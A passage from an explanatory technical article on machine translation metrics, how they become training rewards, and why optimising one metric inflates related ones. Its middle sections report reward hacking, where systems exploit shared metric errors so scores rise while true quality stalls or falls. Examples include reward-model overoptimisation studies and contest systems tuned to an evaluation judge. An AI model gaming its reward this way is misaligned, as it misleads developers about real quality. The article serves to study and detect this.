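# Judging translation systems with metrics independent of their training reward

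## How translations are scored and how the scores came to be used in training

Developers of machine translation systems need to know whether a new version is better than the last one. Having bilingual readers judge the translations is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that give each translation a score. Metrics were first used to compare finished systems, but developers now also use them to build systems, either by training a system to raise its score or by keeping only the outputs that score well. This makes a metric less reliable for comparing systems, because a system tuned to it tends to improve more on that metric, and on others built like it, than it does in the judgement of human readers. Developers therefore look for a second metric that was not used in the tuning and shares few of the first one's errors.

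### Source, reference and segment

The source is the text that a system has to translate. A reference is a human translation of the source, and a metric compares the system's output with it. Metrics and human raters score the output in segments. A segment used to be a sentence and is now often longer. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs yearly contests that compare translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes segments of one or more paragraphs, around 100 words where the material allowed. A system-level score is the average of a system's scores over all segments.

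A reference is only one of many correct translations. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, use the German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben" as an example. "They postponed the meeting again yesterday" and "Yesterday they put the meeting off once more" are both correct. Because *Sie* is also the polite word for "you", "You moved the meeting again yesterday" may also be correct. The number of possibilities multiplies with length, so a paragraph of five sentences, each with three good translations, has 243 good translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, call the set of correct answers "large and usually unknown" and consider this a limit on the accuracy of any automatic metric.

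The reference also isn't always the best translation available. In the 2025 contest, human raters placed it in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced references made from machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed.

### Human ratings

Researchers judge a metric by how closely its scores agree with those of human raters, who mostly follow one of two procedures.

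In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlight the errors, and give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. Freitag and colleagues set the usual weights: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate English–German outputs from the 2020 contest using MQM, the three human translations took the top three places, whereas the contest's own, simpler ratings had put one of them last out of ten.

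Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories used in MQM. The rater marks each error as minor or major, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, one rater gave 70 to a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used a verb meaning "typed in". The median time per paragraph, averaged across raters, was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM, and the MQM experts earned double the hourly wage. ESA and MQM each agreed with an earlier, independent MQM rating on which system was better in 94.9% of system pairs.

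Even so, human rating takes a lot of time. The English–Italian part of the 2025 contest needed 7,740 ratings at about 100 seconds each, or more than 200 hours for one language pair. The 2026 contest, according to *In the Blind* (2026), produced 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors. A newer variant cuts the time by showing the rater several translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on the screen and 77.8 with one. Two raters of the same translation still differed by 17 points out of 100 on average. Human rating is the standard for judging metrics because nothing better exists, but individual scores are noisy, and ranking systems reliably takes hundreds of them.

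### Three kinds of metric

An n-gram metric counts the word or character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. BLEU, from 2002, counts word sequences, and chrF++ counts mostly character sequences. These metrics take little computation, need no training and work for any language that has a reference. Their weakness, which follows from the 243 paragraphs above, is that a good translation in different words shares few sequences with the reference and scores badly. They remain useful where few other metrics work. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers of the 2025 contest used only chrF++ in their automatic ranking, because nobody had established that the newer metrics are reliable for those languages.

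A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. COMET-22, the best-known one, takes in the source, the translation and the reference. Because the network compares meanings as well as wording, it can score "put off" as highly as "postponed". It can also learn patterns from its training data that have nothing to do with quality. BLEURT, MetricX and xCOMET are other learned metrics that can use a reference.

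Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text alone, without a reference. Most QE metrics, such as COMET-Kiwi, are also learned metrics, and a general language model instructed to grade translations can do the same job. QE can score translations of any text in any quantity, including text that no human has ever translated. The drawback is that the metric has no correct answer to compare the translation with. According to the organisers of the 2025 contest, one common failure is giving high scores to fluent output in the wrong language.

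*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints figures showing how well metrics of each kind agreed with the human raters of the 2026 contest. The segment-level figure measures how well differences in a metric's scores match differences in the human scores. The system-level figure measures how well the metric orders pairs of systems. Higher is better in both columns.

| Metric | Kind | Segment level | System level |
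|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | n-gram | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| chrF | n-gram | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | learned, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned, with reference | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | QE | 0.426 | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | QE by a language model | 0.736 | 0.924 |

At the system level, both n-gram metrics in this table agree with the raters better than COMET-22 does, which is odd because learned metrics had overtaken BLEU in earlier years. The unusual references of 2026 may have helped the n-gram metrics. Contestants also commonly tune their systems to COMET and related metrics, which may have contributed to the result.

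### Where a metric enters a system

Once a program can score millions of translations, developers can use its scores to choose training data, to train the system, and to select the finished system's output. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried all three in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*.

To filter the training data, they scored 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs with COMET-QE, an early QE metric, and kept the best 500,000. Compared with ordinary training on all the pairs, ordinary training on this ninth raised COMET from 84.4 to 85.5 and BLEU from 35.0 to 35.5. Such filtering is now routine. The organisers of the 2025 contest supplied COMET-Kiwi scores with most of the training data they recommended, and 15 teams reported elaborate filtering, for instance by QE.

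In training, the metric becomes a reward, the score that the system learns to raise. One way to use a metric like this is preference optimisation. The developer collects pairs of translations of the same source, labels one of each pair as better, and trains the model to make that one more probable relative to the other. Direct Quality Optimization (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*) uses a QE metric in place of human preferences.

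The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own translations and learns from their scores. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. One step of it, for the German sentence about the meeting, might go as follows. The model samples four translations, and the metric scores them (the numbers are invented):

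- "They postponed the meeting again yesterday": 0.90
- "He postponed the meeting again yesterday": 0.86
- "Yesterday they put the meeting off once more": 0.84
- "They have the meeting yesterday again moved": 0.80

The group's mean is 0.85 and its standard deviation about 0.036. Each translation's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

*advantage* = (*reward* − *group mean*) / *group standard deviation*

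This gives advantages of +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The update changes the model's weights to make translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. An extra term usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group's mean.

In this example the metric has made a mistake. "He" is wrong and the third translation is right, but the step makes the wrong one more likely and the right one less likely. The procedure cannot detect this error because the reward is its only information about quality. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets small differences in reward have a large effect. If the four rewards had been a hundred times closer together, the advantages would have been the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)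 lists this among the method's biases, noting that groups with little variation produce large advantages.

The third point is reranking, which leaves the model unchanged. A system usually produces one translation, for example by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). With reranking, the system samples many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. A QE metric can score each candidate directly. With a metric that needs a reference, the system uses minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which the candidates serve as references for one another.

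Suppose the system samples the first three translations above. The metric scores the first against the second at 0.92, the first against the third at 0.84, and the second against the third at 0.78 (invented numbers again, and for simplicity the same in both directions). The first candidate then averages 0.88, the second 0.85 and the third 0.81, so the system outputs the first. MBR decoding picks the candidate most similar on average to the others, on the assumption that a meaning the model produces in many different wordings is probably right.

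MBR decoding with 100 candidates requires about 10,000 comparisons per source sentence, while QE reranking requires 100 scores. Ramos and colleagues translated a test set of 2,999 sentences in 5 minutes without reranking, 183 minutes with QE reranking and 212 minutes with MBR decoding. Reinforcement learning took 288 minutes once and added nothing to the translation time. To avoid this delay during translation, *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) moves the MBR comparison into GRPO training, so the trained model needs to produce only one translation.

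Eleven teams in the 2025 contest reported using MBR decoding. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations two at a time and vote for a winner.

### From BLEU to learned rewards

The first rewards for translation were n-gram scores. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of a reference, which is not quite the same as translating the whole sentence well. Researchers wanted to train on the quality of the complete output, and BLEU, an n-gram score, was already available. Ramos and colleagues note that most early work on reinforcement learning for translation used it.

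*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) cites reports that training systems to raise BLEU brought no real gain in quality, which limited industry's interest. By then BLEU also agreed poorly with human raters on the best systems, while new learned metrics agreed much better. The paper therefore used one of these, BLEURT, as the reward. BLEURT scores rose substantially, and human raters found that the translations conveyed more of the source's meaning and left less out.

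QE also removed the need for references. In English–German experiments by Ramos and colleagues, a system trained on COMET-QE scored 35.96 BLEU, slightly above the 35.55 of a system trained on BLEU itself. A reward that needs no reference makes it possible to train on text that exists in only one language. The reward can also be more detailed than one number per sentence. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026) reward individual tokens according to the errors that xCOMET finds, and translations improved on both automatic metrics and human ratings.

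Learned rewards can improve translations, but they can also produce scores that are hard to interpret. When Ramos and colleagues reranked English–German candidates with COMET-QE in 2024, the translations' COMET-QE score rose from 42.0 to 53.8, their BLEU score fell from 35.5 to 31.5, and their BLEURT score did not change.

Combining several metrics does not guarantee a fair ranking. The organisers of the 2025 contest ranked systems in most language pairs by combining five scoring methods, a mix of learned metrics and language-model judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the result might favour systems that rerank candidate translations. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it considerably below the best systems. The organisers also found that some teams had used one of the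 five methods, a language-model judge meant to reduce the bias, as a reward in training. The human evaluation took many hundreds of hours, which no developer can spend on every new version of a system, so developers need another way to tell whether a higher training score means better translations.

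## Why optimising one metric also inflates the metrics related to it

In the GRPO example, the reward overrated a translation with the wrong pronoun, so training made that translation more likely. If a second metric is also insensitive to pronouns, perhaps because it learned from the same human ratings, its score will rise too, and the developer will have no sign that anything went wrong.

### Metric interference

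Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference and define it formally. Ordinarily a metric *M* takes the source *x*, the system's translation *h*(*x*) and the reference *r*, and returns a score:

*score* = *M*(*x*, *h*(*x*), *r*)

Interference occurs when a metric *M′* has influenced the translation:

*score* = *M*(*x*, *h*(*x*; *M′*), *r*)

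When a translation system is optimised for a metric *M*, it may be scored with *M* itself or with a metric that correlates with *M* for reasons other than translation quality. In either case, the score may be high because the translation is good, or because the system was optimised towards features that *M* overrates.

Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among finished translations, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the system's weights, either through the selection of training data or as a reward. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more, and in their experiments MBR decoding distorted them more than data filtering did. They did not test reinforcement learning, which is also indirect but can change a system far more than filtering does.

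Pombal and colleagues point out that evaluating with a metric the developer did not optimise rests on the often unstated assumption that the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their correlation with human judgement. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) that learned metrics also overrate translations chosen with other learned metrics.

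### A worked model of shared error

A small statistical model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a metric's score for a translation has three parts:

*score* = *Q* + *F* + *E*

A metric's score can be written as *Q* + *F* + *E*, where *Q* is the true quality of the translation, *F* is an error shared by all metrics in the same family, and *E* is an error specific to this metric. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to analyse panels of automatic judges. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed across the candidate translations of one source, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and its correlation with quality is 0.71.

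The system samples 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores on average 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points more than an average candidate. The winner is usually both better than average and overrated. With normal distributions, quality and the two errors contribute to the 2.64 points in proportion to their variances, so quality accounts for 1.32 points, the family's error for 0.66 and the metric's own error for 0.66.

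The same reasoning gives the rise in any other score. It depends on the covariance with the optimised metric, that is, on how far the two move together from candidate to candidate:

*expected rise* = 2.64 × *covariance with the optimised metric* / 2

| | Covariance with the optimised metric | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised metric | 2.0 | 2.64 |
| Relative from the same family | 1.5 | 1.98 |
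| True quality | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| Unrelated metric | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| Metric whose error has a covariance of −0.5 with *F* | 0.5 | 0.66 |

The related metric overstates the true gain by half, although nobody optimised it. Averaging several related metrics removes their individual errors but not *F*, so the average also rises by 1.98. The unrelated metric rises by exactly the true gain, even if it is much noisier than the related one, because its errors are independent of the choice of candidate and average out over a large test set.

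The last row shows that an outside metric can also understate a gain. Suppose the family overrates free paraphrase, while the outside metric underrates it because it counts words shared with the reference. Optimisation will then favour paraphrase, and the outside metric will register only half of the real improvement. With a covariance of −1, its score would not change while quality rose by 1.32. Ramos and colleagues saw BLEU fall when they reranked with COMET-QE. The translations could therefore have been worse, or they could have been good but worded differently from the reference.

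All of these figures increase with the number of candidates. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the optimised metric rises by 3.55, the related metric by 2.66 and quality by 1.77. Afrin and Shihab prove, under an assumption somewhat weaker than normality, that the expected overstatement grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. This growth is slow but has no fixed limit.

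The figures also depend on how much the candidates differ in quality. A strong system may produce 20 translations that are nearly equally good. If the variance of *Q* is 0.25 and the errors stay the same, choosing the highest-scoring of the 20 raises quality by only 0.42 but raises the related metric's score by 1.25, three times as much. In this model, related metrics become less reliable as checks when systems improve.

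Reranking is the simplest case, but the covariance rule extends to training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider a system that has found the best possible trade-off between raising its reward and staying close to the original model. The gain on any other metric *m* is then

*gain in m* = covariance of *m* and *w*, where *w* = exp(*reward*/λ) / average of exp(*reward*/λ)

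The covariance is taken over the original model's outputs for one source, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The result holds for any distribution of scores, and with normal scores it gives the same proportions as the table. Real training, however, falls short of the ideal trade-off. On summarisation and safety tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that GRPO was well below the optimum, while choosing the best of many samples came close to it.

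### When the score rises and quality falls

The best-known experiments on this problem concern reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score the output of chatbots and summarisers. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics serve the same purpose and have the same weaknesses, including sensitivity to features that correlate with quality but are not part of it. The experiments' general findings should therefore carry over to translation, though the effect sizes may differ.

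In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters because human ratings were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled with the large model's preferences. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, either by choosing the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the large reward model's score changed as optimisation continued.

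The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For the best of *n* answers, this formula fitted the large model's score:

*gain* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

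The worked model cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues derive the same rule about shares of variance and note that, under it, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

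A translation metric has the same weakness because it was trained on ratings of ordinary system output, which do not limit its errors on other kinds of text, such as fluent output in the wrong language. These errors can be very large and all in the same direction, so a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5 does not describe them. Metrics trained on the same ratings share this gap and may fail on the same kinds of text.

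Reranking rarely gets that far because it can only choose from outputs the system already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the system a little at each step and samples from the changed system, so after thousands of steps it can reach outputs that the original system would almost never have produced.

Later results support the simple model where optimisation stays close to the original outputs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They liken reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws using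 noisy preferences, which is close to the 20-candidate example. But their two methods, choosing the best of *N* outputs and reweighting the model's outputs, are both forms of selection, so the results provide little evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a reward error also depends on what the system currently produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. For instance, a reward that scores mediocre outputs too low can speed up learning by steering the system away from them. The size of a metric's error is therefore not enough to predict how much harm the error will do in training.

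### Errors shared through pretraining

Most learned metrics begin as a general language network. The network first learns from large amounts of ordinary text (pretraining), then more briefly from human ratings (fine-tuning). Two metrics can therefore start from the same pretrained network even if different teams fine-tuned them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with a common origin make the same errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the same network, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same ratings, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, on a summarisation task, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8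 points.

One reward model then chose the best of several summaries, and the others scored its choice. These are the average scores for the largest size:

| Scored by | Single summary | Best of 2 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose | 0.673 | 1.309 | 2.881 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.673 | 1.245 | 2.631 |
| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.673 | 1.159 | 2.349 |

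When one reward model chose among 64 candidates, the gain measured by other reward models with the same pretraining was 89% as large as the gain it measured itself. For reward models with different pretraining, the figure was 76%. This pattern matches the worked model, and the gap between the two groups grew with the number of candidates. The figure would probably be below 76% for more independent reward models, since all 25 in this comparison had the same architecture and used the same ratings.

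A metric may also be inflated because it was trained on the same ratings as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues judged systems after reinforcement learning using both a larger network fine-tuned on those ratings and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. They found more reward hacking when judging with PaLM 2.

Averaging five separately pretrained reward models gave better results than using one, but all five shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant on the average, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human-rated data. Summaries doubled in length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later explained this mathematically. As the number of reward models grows, the trained system approaches the one that would result from optimising their common average, including any error they all share.

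### Why correlation does not settle whether a metric can serve as a check

A developer cannot identify an independent metric by its low correlation with the reward, or a trustworthy one by its high correlation. Pombal and colleagues report a segment-level correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT, the same as the correlation between the optimised metric and a related metric in the worked model.

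Two more accurate metrics can also correlate at 0.75 without sharing any error, if each is the sum of quality, with a variance of 1, and its own independent error, with a variance of one third. If a system optimises one of them with 20 candidates, that metric rises by 2.16, while quality and the other metric both rise by 1.62. The second metric therefore gives the correct gain in quality, whereas in the previous pair, which had the same correlation, it overstated the gain by half.

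A low correlation is also a poor guide to whether a related metric will be inflated. If the related metric's own error has a variance of 4.5 instead of 0.5, its correlation with the optimised metric is only 0.43, but it still contains *F* and still rises by 1.98.

Two metrics can agree because both measure quality or because both make the same mistakes, and an ordinary correlation mixes the two. The partial correlation separates them by holding quality fixed. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the metrics, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with quality, it equals

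(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

This gives (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5 for the two metrics from one family, and zero for the two accurate metrics because their accuracy explains all of their agreement.

A correlation over a whole test set partly reflects that some sources are easier to translate than others, which doesn't help in choosing between translations of the same source. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge of chatbot answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using this judge to choose the best of four answers achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved.

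Optimisation also concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs, whereas a correlation gives weight to all outputs. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) approximates the human-rated gain from mild optimisation as *A*√*d* + *Bd*, where *d* is now the divergence itself. *A* depends on the metric's ordinary covariance with quality. *B* corrects for how that relation changes as high scores gain weight, and is zero when all the variables are normally distributed. Two metrics with the same correlation with quality can have different values of *B*. On several sets of human ratings, including MQM ratings from WMT, the two terms together predicted the gain better than the first alone. The MQM tests used one rater's scores as the metric and the other raters' scores as the measure of true quality.

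Strong optimisation can change the correlations between metrics. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models agreed less about a system's outputs as reinforcement learning went on, especially if they had been pretrained separately. A correlation measured on ordinary systems before training may not hold afterwards.

### Measuring the errors that metrics share

Holding quality fixed requires a measure of quality from outside the metrics. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to identify the metrics' shared error from their scores alone, because the scores would be the same if part of what we call *F* were really quality. Even perfect agreement among metrics therefore doesn't show that they are right.

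Human ratings supply the missing measure, but they are noisy, and the noise looks like error that the metrics share. If a rater scores a translation too low, every metric seems to have scored it too high compared with that rating. If the rating noise has a variance of 0.5, the errors of two unrelated metrics will appear to have a covariance of 0.5, the same as for the related metrics in the worked model.

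Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two ratings of each translation and measure each metric's error against a different one. The noise then cancels on average if the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the metrics' mistakes. That condition may fail for metrics trained on human ratings, because they can learn the raters' habits along with their judgement.

A similar difficulty affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies built them. Part of that correlation is unavoidable. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters will both answer 70%, and both will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens.

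Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the right answer is known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would produce part of this agreement even between models with no common origin. But a metric used to check the reward fails whenever it makes the same mistake as the reward, whatever the cause.

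Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company as it. Published information did not always reveal which models were related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connected them.

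## Learned metrics: how COMET-22 works and which metrics share its errors

It is easier to find out how a translation metric was built than how a commercial language model was, because metric developers usually publish the pretrained network, the human ratings and the design. Someone training a translation system can therefore work out what a metric has in common with the reward before using it as a check. We start with COMET-22 because many papers report it and most other learned metrics resemble it in their pretrained network, human ratings or design.

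### How COMET-22 computes a score

Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon, developed COMET-22 from a design that Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in *COMET* (2020). Suppose the source is the German sentence about the meeting, the system translates it as "Yesterday they put the meeting off once more", and the reference translation is "They postponed the meeting again yesterday".

COMET-22 first runs the source, the translation and the reference separately through an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). The wording of one text therefore doesn't affect the vectors of another. The encoder is XLM-R, which Meta pretrained on text in about 100 languages by hiding some of the words and having the network fill them in. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, to some extent even across languages.

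XLM-R splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for every token in each of its 24 layers. COMET-22 takes a weighted average over the layers, using weights learned in training, and then a plain average over the tokens. That leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the translation and *r* for the reference. The model then compares the translation with the other two texts, number by number, through products and absolute differences:

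*input* = [*h*, *r*, *h* × *s*, *h* × *r*, |*h* − *s*|, |*h* − *r*|]

For two-number vectors *h* = (0.9, 0.2) and *r* = (0.8, 0.5), *h* × *r* would be (0.72, 0.10) and |*h* − *r*| would be (0.1, 0.3). The real vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so the combined input of six vectors has 6,144.

A small network of regression layers turns this input into a single score, where 1 means a perfect translation. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a version in which these layers have 3,072 and 1,536 units.

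The input does not include the source vector *s* on its own. When Rei, Stewart and colleagues added it to one of their models, agreement with human judgements improved in only eight of 18 language pairs, by a negligible average of 0.0009 in those eight. They reasoned that the encoder aligns different languages poorly and that the reference carries the most important information. The source still affects the score because the input includes its comparison with the translation, which did improve agreement, but the design gives the reference more weight.

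COMET-22 is trained on human direct assessments, in which a rater scores each translation from 0 to 100. WMT collected many of these ratings, often from people who were not professional translators, before it moved to MQM and ESA. Training adjusts the encoder and the regression layers to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and human scores. In the 2020 set-up, the encoder was frozen for the first pass through the data and then trained at a third of the regression layers' learning rate, to preserve what it had learned in pretraining. This can also preserve any weaknesses from pretraining.

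### The released model and the contest entry

The name COMET-22 refers both to the model just described and to an ensemble that includes it. Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *COMET-22* for the ensemble, which they entered in the 2022 WMT metrics contest. The ensemble combines the model, trained on direct assessments from 2017 to 2020, with a network that also learned from MQM ratings and labels each word of the translation as good or bad. This network produces four scores, and the ensemble takes a weighted average of these and the first model's score, with weights tuned separately for each language pair.

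Most developers use a simpler model, Unbabel's *wmt22-comet-da*. Unbabel cites the same paper for it but describes it as a single XLM-R model trained on direct assessments, and labels the released files "WMT 2022 best DA model". In March 2023, Unbabel (2023) made it the default model in its software. Unless a paper says otherwise, a "COMET-22" score almost certainly comes from this single model.

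The difference in accuracy is considerable. Rei, de Souza and colleagues tested both versions on MQM ratings of news translations from 2021. These are averages over Chinese–English, English–German and English–Russian:

| Metric | Segment-level correlation (Kendall's tau) | System pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, ensemble | 0.330 | 74.1% |
| COMET-22, single model trained on direct assessments | 0.289 | 62.8% |
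| BLEURT | 0.278 | 67.5% |
| BLEU | 0.104 | 53.1% |

Although its settings had been tuned on these same ratings, the single model ordered fewer pairs of systems correctly than BLEURT did. The contest results that might lead a developer to choose *wmt22-comet-da* measure the accuracy of a different model.

### COMET-Kiwi and xCOMET

COMET-Kiwi, Unbabel's QE metric (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *CometKiwi*), uses no reference and also compares texts differently from COMET-22. It joins the source and the translation into one sequence before encoding, so the network can compare individual words across the two texts at every layer. COMET-22 compares texts only after reducing each one to a single vector.

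The metric scores translations without references, but the first of its two training stages used them. That stage trained the network on 657,000 direct assessments from WMT and included references to get more training examples from the same ratings. The second stage trained it without references on MLQE-PE, a collection of ratings made for quality estimation.

The 2022 contest entry was again an ensemble, of six models with three encoders. The version Unbabel released, *wmt22-cometkiwi-da*, uses only Microsoft's InfoXLM as its encoder. The choice of encoder made little difference to accuracy. In comparable versions, the average correlation with direct assessments was 0.635 for InfoXLM, 0.631 for XLM-R and 0.632 for Google's RemBERT. As with the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, nearly equal accuracy does not show whether the models make the same errors.

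A year later, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, replaced COMET-Kiwi's InfoXLM encoder, which has 550 million parameters, with XLM-R encoders with 3.5 billion (XL) and 10.7 billion (XXL) parameters, and trained them on more than 940,000 ratings covering 38 language pairs. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.529 for a retrained InfoXLM model to 0.555 for the XXL model. The change also made COMET-Kiwi more similar to COMET-22, because both now use encoders from the XLM-R series.

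xCOMET grew out of the word-labelling network in the COMET-22 ensemble. It marks the errors in a translation and their severity, and it also gives an overall score. It can compare the translation with the source, with the reference, or with both at once. The same network can therefore serve as a QE metric or as a reference-based one, which makes it possible to measure what the reference alone contributes.

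### MetricX, BLEURT and BERTScore

MetricX is Google's counterpart to COMET. It predicts an MQM-style error score, so lower is better. Versions up to 2024 used Google's multilingual network mT5. For MetricX-25, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model. They removed its ability to generate text and added a regression layer that outputs a score.

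Juraska and colleagues first trained the metric on direct assessments from 2015 to 2023, then on an equal mixture of direct assessments and MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023. A label in the input indicates which kind of score to predict. They also added artificial examples of bad translations that are rare in the WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. These examples cover some of the unusual outputs that a translation system may start to produce during training.

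BLEURT, also from Google, compares the translation with the reference without using the source. The commonly used version, BLEURT-20, is a RemBERT model fine-tuned on WMT ratings. The network processes the translation and the reference together, as COMET-Kiwi does with the translation and the source.

BERTScore uses a pretrained network but no human ratings. The network computes a vector for every token in the translation and the reference. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and summarises how close the matches are. "Postponed" can match "put off" fairly well because their vectors are similar.

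In the 2020 COMET paper, Rei and colleagues tested what human ratings add by running BERTScore on the same small version of XLM-R that their own models used. A COMET model trained on WMT ratings agreed with human judgements better than BERTScore in seven of eight language pairs out of English, with a correlation of 0.427 against 0.369 for English–German. A metric built without human ratings cannot have learned the raters' habits, but it is usually less accurate.

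### Which metrics are related

| Metric | Developer | Pretrained network | Human ratings | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (released model) | Unbabel | XLM-R Large | WMT direct assessments, 2017–2020 | required |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 (released model) | Unbabel | InfoXLM Large | the same, plus MLQE-PE | not used |
| COMET-Kiwi-23 XL and XXL | Unbabel | XLM-R XL and XXL | WMT direct assessments, MLQE-PE, some MQM, newer ratings for Indian languages | not used |
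| xCOMET XL and XXL | Unbabel | XLM-R XL and XXL | direct assessments, then MQM | optional |
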